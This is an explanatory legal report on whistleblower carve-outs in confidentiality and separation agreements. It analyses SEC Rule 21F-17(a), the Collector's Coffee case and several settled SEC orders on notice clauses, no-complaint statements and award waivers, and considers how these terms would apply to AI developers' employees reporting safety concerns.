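# Whistleblower carve-outs in AI developers' confidentiality clauses

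## What a whistleblower carve-out does and how its wording is tested

A whistleblower carve-out is the sentence in a confidentiality agreement that exempts certain reports to authorities from the agreement's restrictions. US companies have a strong reason to include one, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, penalizes companies whose agreements discourage people from contacting it. AI developers' staff sign the same kinds of agreement, but some of what they might want to report has little to do with securities, such as a model that could help somebody build a weapon or a safety test that the company cut short. The SEC may be the wrong place to report such concerns, and an employee might prefer a state attorney general, the EU AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models) or an AI safety institute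 (a government body that tests advanced AI). Whether a carve-out written to satisfy the SEC covers a report like that depends on its exact words.

### The contract terms

A confidentiality clause forbids employees from disclosing their employer's non-public information. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, accepts in *SEC Prevails in Case Challenging its Anti-Gag Rule* that these clauses have proper uses, such as protecting intellectual property. At an AI developer, that would include training methods, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and unpublished test results. But the clause also covers safety problems the company has not announced, because they are non-public information too.

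A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, whether or not it reveals confidential information. An engineer could break the clause by calling the company's published safety report careless.

Either term can appear in the contract an employee signs on the first day, and again in a separation agreement, which the employee signs on leaving, usually in exchange for severance pay or other benefits. They also turn up in less obvious places. In *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026), the law firm Debevoise advises companies to check equity agreements, consulting agreements, codes of conduct, training materials and agreements with investors. One person may therefore be covered by several documents, and a good carve-out in one does not necessarily fix a bad clause in another.

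The carve-out exempts certain disclosures from these clauses. Without it, an employee who takes an internal document to a regulator has broken the contract as written, and the employer can sue or try to claw back severance pay. A court might well refuse to enforce the clause, but the employee has to decide whether to disclose before any court has ruled, often with only the contract's wording to go on. This is why regulators care about wording that no company has ever tried to enforce.

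### Rule 21F-17(a)

Dinoso and Jencka (2026), in *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections*, define a whistleblower as someone who reports suspected wrongdoing to a person or body with the authority to act on it. Congress sought to encourage whistleblowers in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, banning employers from retaliating against whistleblowers and creating a programme of cash awards for them.

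A contract term that takes away an SEC whistleblower award can cost the person signing it millions of dollars. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*. The case must produce sanctions of more than $1 million. Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* cites SEC figures of about $562 million paid to 106 people from 2012 through the 2020 fiscal year, an average of more than $5 million each.

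To carry out the Act, the SEC (2011) adopted rules that took effect on August 12, 2011. One of them, Rule 21F-17, appears in its current form in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations). Under paragraph (a), "No person may take any action to impede" somebody else from communicating directly with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". Such actions include "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The paragraph excepts agreements about information from the legal representation of a client, so it applies differently to a company's lawyers than to its engineers.

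The words "No person" in Rule 21F-17(a) cover unlisted companies as well as listed ones, and the SEC has brought cases against both. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law. An agreement that left employees free to call the SEC but banned every call to a state attorney general would not violate the rule, though it might break other laws. Reports about a safety problem are protected only if they also concern a possible securities violation, for example because the company misled its investors about the problem. In 2024, whistleblowers took a complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the SEC.

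### Collector's Coffee

The best evidence of how the rule works in court comes from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee, Inc. and Mykalai Kontilai* (Marrero, 2025). Collector's Coffee was a private company set up to sell sports memorabilia. Its founder, Kontilai, raised nearly $30 million from about 200 investors, mostly by promising a website for trading collectibles, and took millions of it for personal use. Marrero, the federal judge in the case, described what happened when investors complained. In 2015 the company bought back some of their shares for $50,015, and those investors promised not to contact government agencies in order to prompt an investigation. In 2017 two more investors sued. The company agreed to return their $1.5 million, and they promised not to initiate any communication with the SEC or any other federal, state or local agency.

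The 2017 agreement had its own carve-out, which let the investors talk to a regulator only in response to a subpoena. When SEC staff approached them, the investors cited the agreement and refused to answer questions voluntarily. They cooperated only after the SEC served subpoenas. Kontilai and the company then sued them for breach, even though the carve-out allowed them to respond to subpoenas, and told other investors about the lawsuit.

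The SEC sued in 2019. Kontilai and the company argued that Section 21F protects only employees and that the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing a rule that covered anyone else. Judge Marrero rejected this argument in July 2021. The statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information about a violation, and the court found no sign that Congress meant to protect only employees, according to Kramer Levin. Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022) describes the ruling as the first to extend the protections to outside investors. This implies that an AI developer's contractors, outside testers and shareholders are protected too.

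Four months later, Marrero (2021) ruled on liability in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc. et al*, holding that the agreements expressly prevented investors from talking to the SEC, that the defendants had sued to stop them from doing so, and that these were "undoubtedly" actions to impede. The 2017 promise had also barred contact with every other agency in the country, but Rule 21F-17(a) gave the court no basis to rule on that.

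The penalties Marrero set in March 2025 clarify whether the wording alone was a violation or only the wording together with the lawsuit, which the liability ruling had left slightly unclear. The company had to pay $400,000 for entering into the 2015 agreement, $576,158 for entering into the 2017 agreement, and another $576,158 for suing to enforce it. Kontilai owed smaller sums on the same three counts. The 2015 agreement therefore drew its own penalty, even though the lawsuit concerned only the 2017 one.

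### How much the precedents weigh

Nearly everything else known about the SEC's reading of the rule comes from settled orders, in which the SEC sets out findings and a penalty and the company accepts them without a trial. No judge tests the reasoning. A footnote in the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the most prominent recent example, states that the findings do not bind any other person or entity. On May 18, 2026, the SEC dropped a policy, more than fifty years old, of settling only with defendants who promised not to deny its allegations in public. A company can now pay the penalty and still publicly deny wrongdoing.

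The orders also rest on a clause's potential to discourage a report. Jenner & Block points out that the SEC has brought these cases without evidence that the company enforced the clause or that anyone stayed silent because of it. That seems a reasonable way to read "any action to impede", since people deterred by a contract do not usually tell the regulator. It is still the regulator's reading, however, and most of the companies paid without contesting it. Zuckerman Law counted 14 enforcement actions under the rule by the time of the 2021 rulings, and Collector's Coffee was the first defendant to challenge the SEC's authority to bring one.

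In May 2026, the law firm Troutman wrote in *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) that all of the SEC's whistleblower-protection actions had ended in settlements, so no court had decided whether the disputed language impedes anyone. This is wrong as written. Collector's Coffee did not settle, and Troutman had covered the liability ruling in *SDNY Backs SEC Whistleblower Protections, Clarifying Their Scope* (2021). The statement does hold for the kind of agreement that most companies use. Collector's Coffee involved a flat ban on going to the authorities, imposed by people who were hiding a fraud. The typical settled order involves a form contract that lets employees talk to the SEC but requires them to notify the company first or waive any award. Marrero did not have to decide whether such a condition is an "action to impede", and a company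 would have room to argue that it is not.

It could also attack the rule itself. Another law firm, Allen Matkins, disagrees with Marrero in *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, arguing that the statute restrains employers and not "persons", that the word "impede" appears nowhere in it, and that the SEC's use of the word is "impossibly broad". Marrero's rulings do not bind other judges, and the magistrate judge who first heard the challenge, Gorenstein (2021), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Collector's Coffee Inc., et al*, merely assumed that the rule was valid because the defendants had argued the point so badly. Courts have also become less willing to accept the SEC's reading of a statute. The National Law Review describes a recent order in which the federal appeals court above Marrero's insisted on interpreting a different securities statute for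 itself. The challenge is not frivolous, but it does not look likely to succeed, because Congress expressly gave the SEC power to make rules for the whistleblower programme and Marrero relied on the text and purpose of the statute.

Gorenstein also pointed out that a court owes no deference to the position an agency takes in litigation and must decide whether the conduct violates the text of the rule. For someone drafting a contract, the settled orders are therefore a good guide to what SEC staff will penalize but a weaker guide to what a judge would hold. Most companies draft to satisfy the staff, which is sensible, since a clause the SEC objects to costs money whether or not a judge would have agreed.

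### The sample clause and five questions

A company that had followed the SEC's cases only loosely might end up with a sentence like this invented one, the sample clause:

> "Nothing in this Agreement prohibits Employee from providing information to the Securities and Exchange Commission or any other federal, state or local agency about a possible violation of law, to the extent permitted by law."

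It looks generous. To find out how generous it is, a reader can ask five questions, which work for any carve-out.

1. Who may speak? The sample clause frees "Employee". The people whom Collector's Coffee silenced were investors, and an AI developer also has contractors, outside testers and former staff.
2. To which body? The clause names the SEC and then adds "any other federal, state or local agency".
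3. About what subject? The information has to be about "a possible violation of law".
4. On what conditions? The words to look at here are "to the extent permitted by law", along with anything elsewhere in the contract that limits how a person may report. One such limit is a notice clause, which requires the employee to tell the employer about a disclosure to an authority or a request from one. The subpoena-only exception in the 2017 Collector's Coffee agreement was another.
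5. At what financial cost? An agreement can permit a report and still make it expensive, most directly through an award waiver, by which the employee gives up any payment that a government programme offers for a successful report. The sample clause has no words about money at all.

An AI safety concern can make the third question hard to answer. Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and the company decides to release it anyway, where no law forbids the release and no investor has been told anything false. A government would badly want to know about the finding, but it is not clearly information about "a possible violation of law". If it is not, the sample clause leaves the confidentiality clause in force.

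## Telling the employer about a report: BlueLinx, Activision Blizzard and Two Sigma

A carve-out can name the right agency and the right subject and still deter many people from reporting if its conditions let the employer find out. Some companies made employees ask permission before talking to anyone, some made them give notice, and others asked departing employees to sign a statement that they had made no report. The SEC has penalized companies for each of these practices, beginning in 2015 with KBR's permission requirement.

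KBR, a listed company based in Houston, investigated complaints of illegal or unethical conduct internally, and its investigators had witnesses sign a form at the start of the interview. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), witnesses promised not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and accepted that they could lose their jobs for breaking that promise. The form was older than Rule 21F-17(a), and company policy did not require it. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the form, but it still found a violation, because a witness who wanted to repeat to the SEC what she had told the investigator first needed permission from the company's lawyers. KBR paid $130,000.

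KBR also rewrote the form to say that employees could report possible violations of federal law or regulation to any government body without the law department's approval, and that they were "not required to notify the company" about it. Without that last promise, KBR could have dropped the approval requirement but still made employees tell the company about their reports, which would have kept much of the deterrent. SEC examiners soon looked for both kinds of requirement. WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016) gives their list of suspect terms, which includes any requirement to "notify and/or obtain consent" before disclosing confidential information, unless the contract exempts voluntary communications with the SEC.

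### BlueLinx and the identification argument

BlueLinx, an Atlanta distributor of building products with about 1,700 employees, used several forms of severance agreement. The SEC's *In the Matter of BlueLinx Holdings Inc* (2016) reproduces the important parts. Under one form, departing employees could not disclose confidential information "unless compelled by law and after notice to BlueLinx". Confidential information meant any data about the business that the employee had learned through the job. Anyone unsure whether something counted had to ask the legal department in writing, which could alert the company to a planned report to a regulator. Other forms allowed disclosure only with the company's written consent or where the law required it.

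In June 2013, nearly two years after the SEC's rule took effect, BlueLinx made its agreements more restrictive. Most non-managers who received severance signed a short letter agreement, which had contained no confidentiality clause until the company added one. Anyone legally required to disclose information now had to give the legal department prompt written notice, "in time to permit the Company to seek an appropriate protective order" (a court order restricting what someone must hand over or who may see it). BlueLinx also added a carve-out that named the SEC, but it applied only "if applicable law requires" and came with an award waiver, an early version of the waivers in later cases. About 160 people signed agreements with the new terms.

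The SEC reasoned that BlueLinx's notice requirement was an impediment because it made no exception for the SEC. Employees therefore had to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and risking their severance pay and benefits.

This identification argument depends on the legal protections for a whistleblower's anonymity. Section 21F (U.S. Code, 2020) forbids the SEC and its staff, with some exceptions, to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal who a whistleblower is. People can also report anonymously through a lawyer, and the National Whistleblower Center explains that they then have to give their name only if they are to receive an award. A notice clause defeats both protections because it requires the whistleblower to identify herself to the company. If she refuses, she breaks the contract and may lose her severance. Presumably,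 many people would avoid both problems by not reporting.

BlueLinx establishes that the SEC regards a notice requirement as an impediment, but not what it would have done about notice alone. Read literally, the notice terms applied to disclosures that the law compelled, while the confidentiality clauses banned voluntary reports to the SEC, subject after 2013 to the defective carve-out. The order blurs this distinction by describing a duty to notify the legal department before disclosing any business information to any third party. The SEC's announcement, *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016), focused mainly on the award waiver, and the order does not divide the $265,000 penalty between the waiver and the notice terms.

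### The "Protected Rights" clause

BlueLinx also had to adopt replacement wording, which is unusually useful to anyone drafting a carve-out because the SEC accepted it word for word. The company undertook to put a paragraph headed "Protected Rights" into all its severance agreements and any other employee agreement that restricted the use of confidential information. The paragraph has three sentences:

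- Nothing in the agreement limits the employee's ability to file a charge or complaint with the SEC, three named federal agencies that deal with employment and workplace safety, or "any other federal, state or local governmental agency or commission".
- Nor does it limit the employee's ability to communicate with any of these bodies or take part in their investigations, "including providing documents or other information, without notice to the Company".
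- It does not limit the right to receive an award for information given to any of them.

The second sentence is the most important. It settles whether the employee must notify the employer, and it makes clear that she can hand over documents as well as talk, which somebody holding an internal test report would want to know. The sample clause lets the employee provide "information" but doesn't specify whether that includes documents. It also doesn't mention notice, so a notice requirement elsewhere in the contract would still apply.

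The sample clause and the BlueLinx paragraph also differ in the subjects they cover, which the SEC may not have intended. The sample clause covers only information about "a possible violation of law", while the BlueLinx paragraph lets employees "communicate" with an agency without limiting the subject. The tester whose company lawfully releases a model that helps with biological weapons could take her finding to a federal agency under the BlueLinx wording, but she could not be sure that the sample clause would let her. Neither text mentions a foreign authority.

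Within two weeks, another federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), took the same view of notice. OSHA, part of the US Labor Department, enforces a number of whistleblower laws and reviews settlements between employers and people who have brought retaliation complaints. Garrahan (2016), in the memo *New policy guidelines for approving settlement agreements in whistleblower cases*, told OSHA's regional staff to reject any term that required a person to notify the employer before filing a complaint or voluntarily talking to the government. Her suggested replacement protects the right to provide information "without prior notice". OSHA has since archived the memo and warns that it may no longer be policy. OSHA's current guidance, *Settling a Whistleblower Case*, still rules out "gag" provisions that discourage people from giving information to the government,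 but it does not mention notice specifically.

### Activision Blizzard

The case against Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, isolates the notice problem better because its separation agreements permitted voluntary reports. Former employees could make "truthful representations in connection with a report or complaint to an administrative agency", but they had to notify the company of "a disclosure obligation or request within one business day" of learning about it and let the company try to limit the disclosure. Most of the agreements also had a general carve-out stating that nothing in them prevented the signer from communicating with regulators, including the SEC, or filing a charge with them. In February 2023, the SEC settled with the company over agreements used from 2016 to 2021, finding that they violated Rule 21F-17(a) despite the carve-out.

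Summaries of the case often get the timing wrong. The law firm Katten wrote in *SEC's ESG Task Force Strikes Again* that employees had to notify the company one business day before speaking to an agency about a report or complaint, which would have been a considerably harsher clause. The deadline actually ran from when the former employee learned of an obligation or request to disclose information. The SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023) also describes a duty to give notice "if they received a request for information from the Commission's staff". On the natural reading, a former employee who filed a complaint on her own initiative did not owe the company notice of it, because she had received no request and was under no obligation to disclose anything.

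She would have owed notice as soon as an investigator called back with a question. Investigators who take a complaint seriously usually call back, so the clause would have exposed many of the people with something worth reporting, only a little later than Katten's version. It also applied to people who had never complained but whom SEC staff approached as possible witnesses, as happened to the investors in Collector's Coffee.

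The general carve-out did not help because it does not contradict the notice requirement. An employee can obey both by answering the SEC's questions and telling the company within a day that the SEC asked them. Permission to speak does not cancel a duty to tell someone else about it, and a reader with no legal training would have no reason to think it did. The sample clause has the same weakness because it says only that nothing in the agreement "prohibits" the employee from providing information, and a notice clause does not prohibit that. A drafter who wants to remove the duty has to do so expressly, as KBR and BlueLinx did.

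The notice clause probably accounted for a small part of Activision Blizzard's $35 million penalty, since KBR and BlueLinx had paid $130,000 and $265,000 for contract wording. The SEC announced one figure for both the clause and a failure of disclosure controls, the procedures by which a listed company gathers what it may need to tell investors. Activision Blizzard knew that attracting and keeping staff was a particularly important business risk, yet it had no system for collecting and analysing complaints of workplace misconduct across its business units.

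### Peirce's dissent

SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the settlement and explained why in a statement on the SEC website. She thought both charges were wrong. On the separation agreements, she objected that the order never explained how a notice requirement impeded anyone and said only that the wording undermined the rule's purpose. She argued that the rule forbids actions to impede communication with the SEC, not everything that might undermine its purpose by discouraging reports.

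Peirce also argued from the wording of the contract. She wrote that the notice requirement "is about communications with the company, not communications with the Commission". In her view, it did not stop a former employee from starting or continuing to talk to an agency. She would therefore have found no violation even if the company had enforced the requirement, which it had never done as far as the SEC knew. She thought the general carve-out removed any remaining doubt.

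Peirce's criticism of the order's reasoning seems fair, because an agency that penalizes a company should explain what was wrong with its contract. But the explanation was already in the 2016 BlueLinx order, and Peirce does not answer it. Requiring people to tell someone else about a conversation can deter them from having it. If the law let anyone consult a divorce lawyer provided they told their spouse within one business day, fewer people would consult one, even though no consultation was prohibited.

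The text of the rule also gives Peirce less support than she suggests. The version on eCFR lists "threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement as an example of impeding. A threatened employee can still contact the SEC, but doing so is probably riskier, and a notice clause also adds risk. Peirce could reply that such a threat attaches a punishment to the communication itself, whereas her notice clause punishes only a failure to notify. That distinction is real, and a court might accept it. It matters less if the employee mainly fears being identified, because complying with the clause would identify them to the employer.

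Her point about limits is stronger. If the rule prohibited anything that discourages reports, it would be absurdly broad, and even a generous bonus for long service might violate it. The identification argument is narrower because it applies only to terms that take away the confidentiality Congress specifically gave whistleblowers. It is also weaker where there is no secret left to keep, for instance where the employee has already complained openly to her manager and the company knows that the SEC is investigating.

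The Activision Blizzard clause required former employees to give notice and also not to interfere while the company tried to protect its information. The second requirement is hard to defend even on Peirce's own terms. She treats it as harmless because the employee could keep talking, but its purpose is to give the company a chance to narrow what the agency receives, which is hard to see as only about communications with the company. No court has ruled on the question, so her dissent is still the best available outline of a defence for a company contesting a notice clause.

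### Statements that no report exists: CBRE and Two Sigma

An employer can get the same information by asking for it on the employee's last day. CBRE, a commercial real estate firm in Dallas, did this from 2011 to 2022. According to the SEC (2023), employees who wanted separation pay had to sign a release attesting that they had not filed a complaint against the company with any federal agency. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Sweeps Up More Companies Over Whistleblower-Impeding Language* (2023) quotes the wording, which also covered complaints to state and local agencies and to any court. Employees could not sign before their termination date, so the statement covered their entire employment and any gap between leaving and signing. Bisnow's *CBRE Hit With $375K Penalty For Violating SEC's Whistleblower Protection Rule* reports that 884 employees signed the release in the final two years.

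In 2015 CBRE had added a familiar carve-out, under which nothing in the agreement was to "be construed to prohibit" the employee from filing a charge with the SEC, the Justice Department, two employment agencies or a comparable federal, state or local agency, or from taking part in their investigations. The SEC responded that the carve-out was "prospective in application", so it could not undo the deterrent created by the employee's statement (Cooley PubCo, 2023).

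To see what the SEC meant, suppose an employee complains to the SEC in March and loses her job in June. The carve-out in her separation agreement allows her to file complaints, but the agreement also requires her to declare that she has not filed any. Her March complaint makes that declaration false. She could sign anyway and risk the company demanding its money back when it learns of the complaint. She could refuse to sign and lose the severance pay. Or she could ask the company to remove the declaration, which would more or less reveal that she had complained. Colleagues who have never complained will sign readily, so even hesitating could make the company suspect her.

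A statement about the past can still deter reporting, although it cannot impede a report that somebody has already made. The SEC will often want to talk to the complainant again, and she now has a financial reason to avoid it. Employees who know what the company's exit paperwork looks like may also hold off on reporting while they still work there. The deterrent is weaker than a notice clause in one respect, because a person who waits until she has signed can then file a complaint without having made a false statement. But the misconduct continues while she waits, and by the time she files she no longer has access to the evidence.

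CBRE's penalty was $375,000, and the company got some credit for its response. It rewrote its agreements, contacted more than 800 people who had signed the release and, according to Arnold & Porter, trained over 100,000 employees worldwide.

Two Sigma, an investment firm, made the same mistake, and in January 2025 the SEC explained the problem more explicitly. The National Law Review quotes its finding that departing staff had to "state as fact" that they had filed no complaint with any governmental agency. The SEC said this requirement "could identify whistleblowers" and could stop them from receiving payments and benefits after they left. Each effect made the requirement an action to impede. Two Sigma's agreements also had a carve-out, but the SEC still penalized the firm. The total penalty was $90 million, but most of that was for other charges, so CBRE's $375,000 is a better guide to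 the penalty for such a statement alone.

Neither company could say the objection was new. In 2016, Garrahan had told OSHA's staff to reject terms that required people to affirm they had not gone to the government, saying that such terms compromise confidential reporting arrangements. Her memo applied only to settlements that OSHA reviewed, but any employment lawyer could have read it.

The sample clause would not cure a no-complaint statement, for the same reason CBRE's carve-out did not. Even the BlueLinx paragraph may not cure it, since it protects an employee's "ability" to communicate without notice, which most naturally refers to future communications. KBR's version is better because it frees employees from having to notify the company "that I have made such reports", which covers reports already made. The simplest solution is to leave the no-complaint statement out. A company that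 wants to know whether a departing employee is suing it can ask about private lawsuits and say expressly that the question excludes anything sent to a government body.

### Notice in a small team

None of these orders involved an AI developer, so the analysis below of how the same terms would work at one is inference, not a regulator's finding.

In a company the size of BlueLinx, dozens of people might know about a problem with the accounts, so if the SEC asks questions, the company has many possible sources to consider. But a dangerous result from a test on an unreleased AI model may be known only to the handful of people who ran the test and the manager who read their summary. If one of them leaves and then has to notify the company that an agency has requested information, the company will be able to infer the subject of the request because so few people worked on the test.

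Notice matters even in a team of five, where the employer might guess the source anyway, because a signed letter confirms who it is. A company that only suspects somebody risks punishing the wrong person, and the real source can stay silent. Notice within one business day also tells the employer about the report early, perhaps before the agency has learned which documents to ask for.

Being identified may also do more harm in this line of work. A specialist in testing advanced models has few potential employers, and the people who would interview her may know her former managers. Section 21F, in the U.S. Code, entitles a whistleblower who wins a retaliation case to reinstatement and double back pay. Those remedies help her considerably against the company that dismissed her, but not against another that quietly decides not to hire her.

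Developers may have a good reason to want notice of some reports. A test report might describe in detail how a model helped with a weapon, and the company could reasonably worry that a former employee would attach it to an ordinary email. A contract can address that worry by requiring staff to send such material through an agency's secure channel, without requiring them to tell the company that they have done so.

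## Giving up whistleblower awards: Foot Locker and earlier orders

A company can violate SEC Rule 21F-17(a) by making departing staff give up whistleblower awards, even if it leaves them free to contact the SEC and doesn't require them to tell the company about it. The retailer Foot Locker did this between July 2020 and June 2024, when about 148 people signed separation agreements that allowed them to report to the SEC but waived any award for doing so. The SEC lists senior executives among them, along with staff in finance, legal, supply chain and operations, some of whom would have been well placed to notice a fraud. The SEC's order against Foot Locker, dated May 22, 2026, was the first settlement of this kind since January 2025, according to Debevoise.

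### The Foot Locker clause

Foot Locker's several templates for layoffs and individual departures all contained the same clause. It opened with a carve-out under which the agreement "does not prevent you from filing a charge or participating in an investigation" by a government agency. It named the SEC, the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination, and comparable state or local bodies. The carve-out could have been broader, because an informal call to SEC staff is not obviously "filing a charge", but the SEC did not object to it.

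After the word "However", the agreement has the employee give up "any award of monetary or other benefits", which plainly includes an SEC award, and "any other legal or equitable relief whatsoever", which would include back pay or getting her job back. The waiver applies to the results of a charge or proceeding brought "by you, anyone else on your behalf, or otherwise". The last two words seem to cover even an investigation that the SEC started itself and the former employee joined later as a witness. The only exception is if the agreement "is invalidated", so to recover her right to an award she would first have to overturn the contract that paid her severance.

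A final sentence extends the waiver to "personal relief" that an agency seeks on the employee's behalf, or that she might receive as a member of a class. This is the language of discrimination cases, in which an agency may sue an employer to recover a worker's lost pay. The drafter evidently had a different agency in mind, since the SEC does not sue companies to obtain awards for whistleblowers.

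The SEC was not aware of any attempt to enforce the waiver, or of anyone who had stayed silent because of it. It still found that the waiver "raised impediments to participation in the Commission's whistleblower program", because people had to give up possible awards to get severance.

The SEC penalized Foot Locker even though the company had started removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it. The company missed some of its templates, and the waiver stayed in use until June. Troutman writes that Foot Locker had removed the language before the contact, but the SEC found only that the removal had begun by then. Debevoise writes that the contact came in June 2024 and prompted the last updates, but the order does not give a date for the contact.

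Troutman also writes that Foot Locker settled "without admitting or denying" the findings, but the order has only "without admitting". The omission is deliberate, since the SEC had dropped its no-denial policy four days earlier. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), it will also not enforce no-denial promises that companies have already made, so companies that settled earlier award-waiver cases can now dispute the findings.

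### Monolith Resources

Foot Locker was listed on the New York Stock Exchange while it used the clause, but Monolith Resources, a Nebraska energy and technology company, was privately held. According to the SEC (2023), Monolith used a waiver of whistleblower awards from February 2020 until early March 2023 and paid $225,000. *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023) adds that Monolith had 236 employees and that the waiver appeared in only 22 agreements.

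Monolith's carve-out was at least as generous as the sample clause. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Brings Additional Enforcement Actions Based on Employment Agreements* (2023) quotes its statement that nothing was "intended to limit in any way your right or ability to file a charge". Elsewhere, the agreement preserved former employees' right to take part in an agency's action "but not the right to recover money damages" or other individual relief from it. The SEC considered the carve-out insufficient because it did not restore the financial incentive to report.

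The sample clause would fail in the same way, since an award waiver, like a notice clause, does not prohibit anyone from providing information. Monolith fixed the problem by adding that nothing would "bar or impede in any way your ability to seek or receive" an award from a government agency. But it limited this to awards for "protected 'whistleblower' activity", so the employee must work out whether her report counts as protected. The award sentence that BlueLinx adopted in 2016 is safer because it has no such condition.

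Lawyers disagree about how far Monolith extends the rule to private companies. Aderton, Littman and Rubin (2024), in *Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement*, write that the private companies the SEC has pursued had sold securities privately. *Think Because You Are a Private Company* says Monolith shows that the SEC will also pursue private companies that do not deal in securities directly. A large AI developer that raises money by selling shares to private investors is within the SEC's reach on either view.

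### Seven settlements in September 2024

On September 9, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven listed companies that had used award waivers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) reproduces a typical one. The employee keeps "any right that cannot be waived under law", including the right to file a charge, "provided, however, that I disclaim and waive any right to share" in a monetary award. The proviso would have discouraged employees from treating an SEC award as a right that could not be waived.

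The same waiver appears almost word for word in the SEC's *In the Matter of TransUnion* (2024) and *In the Matter of AppFolio, Inc* (2024). Acadia runs behavioural healthcare facilities, TransUnion is a credit bureau and AppFolio sells property management software, so their lawyers most likely worked from a common template. AppFolio also had a second version, in which a former employee gave up "any monetary or non-monetary relief" connected with a charge or investigation. The SEC treated both versions as violations.

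BCLP's *SEC again cracks down on companies that restrict whistleblowers* (2024) gives the number of agreements in each case. The last column of the table below divides the penalty by that number. The table includes Monolith and Foot Locker for comparison.

| Company | Agreements with an award waiver | Other agreements at issue | Penalty | Penalty per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith (2023) | 22 | 0 | $225,000 | about $10,200 |
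| Acadia Healthcare | 98 | 56 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 |
| AppFolio | 3 | 68 | $692,250 | $9,750 |
| a.k.a. Brands | 40 | 1 | $399,750 | $9,750 |
| TransUnion | 29 | 3 | $312,000 | $9,750 |
| LSB Industries | 16 | 0 | $156,000 | $9,750 |
| IDEX | 3 | 0 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Smart for Life | 2 | 0 | $19,500 | $9,750 |
| Foot Locker (2026) | 148 | 0 | $148,000 | $1,000 |

Covington's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Reaffirms Focus on Anti-Whistleblower Provisions in Employee Agreements* (2024) notes that the SEC did not explain the size of the penalties, but that they "seem to bear some relation to the number of contracts". The relation is closer than this suggests, since five of the seven companies paid exactly $9,750 per agreement. Acadia's lower rate may be a discount for starting to correct its templates before SEC staff contacted it. IDEX's $75,000 looks like a minimum penalty, which the SEC presumably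 waived for Smart for Life because the company had $8,890 in cash.

The "other agreements" in the table were mostly worse than award waivers. Acadia's 56 agreements made people promise not to file complaints at all, and AppFolio's 68 were consulting agreements that barred contractors from volunteering information to the government. The SEC seems to have set the same penalty for each of these as for a waiver that left the right to report intact. Either it regarded the two as equally harmful, which is hard to believe, or it wanted a simple formula.

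Debevoise suggests that the $1,000 rate in Foot Locker could signal a more formulaic approach to penalties. Based on the 2024 figures, the SEC appears to have already had a formula and to have since cut the rate by about 90%. At Acadia's rate, Foot Locker would have paid $1.33 million.

### Why employers write award waivers

The waivers come from employment law, where they are mostly legitimate. A departing employee who might have a discrimination claim can settle it in return for severance, but she cannot sign away her right to complain to the government. The EEOC's *Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* tells workers that they may file a charge even after signing a release, and that a term preventing them from doing so is unenforceable. But HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the guidance also acknowledges court rulings under which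 people who sign can forfeit their right to recover money from the employer.

At least one legal settlement even required this arrangement. SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, quotes a consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order) that specified language for Kodak's future releases. Signers could file a charge with the EEOC but had to waive any monetary damages from it. An employer's lawyer who copied that language had good reason to think it was safe.

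The problem arose when drafters added more agencies to the list. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *SEC Brings Enforcement Action For Violation of Its Whistleblower Protection Provision* (2016) explains that people may waive recovery on charges before the EEOC or the National Labor Relations Board, which have no whistleblower programme like the SEC's. BlueLinx named both agencies and the SEC in a single sentence with one waiver at the end, and Foot Locker's clause follows the same pattern.

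But an SEC award differs from money paid in a discrimination case. The employer pays that money to compensate the worker for a wrong done to her, so it makes sense for the employer to buy out the claim. The government pays an SEC award in return for information about a wrong that was usually done to somebody else. Because the employer doesn't pay the award, it benefits from a waiver only if the waiver makes a report less likely.

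### Is a right to report without payment enough?

A company contesting one of these cases could argue that waiving an award does not impede anyone from reporting to the SEC. Rule 21F-17(a) protects "communicating directly" with SEC staff, and Foot Locker's former employees could still do that after signing. They gave up the chance of an award in exchange for severance they were free to refuse. The company could add that people report crimes to the police without expecting payment.

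The SEC replies that Congress made the money part of the programme's design. Its Acadia order quotes a 2010 Senate committee report that called the minimum payout "a critical component" of the programme, because people would weigh it against "the enormous risk of blowing the whistle". The minimum is 10 percent, so even the smallest qualifying case should pay over $100,000 if the government collects in full. When announcing the 2024 settlements, Jason Burt, who directed the SEC's Denver office, said the waivers "severely" impede would-be whistleblowers, according to KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules*.

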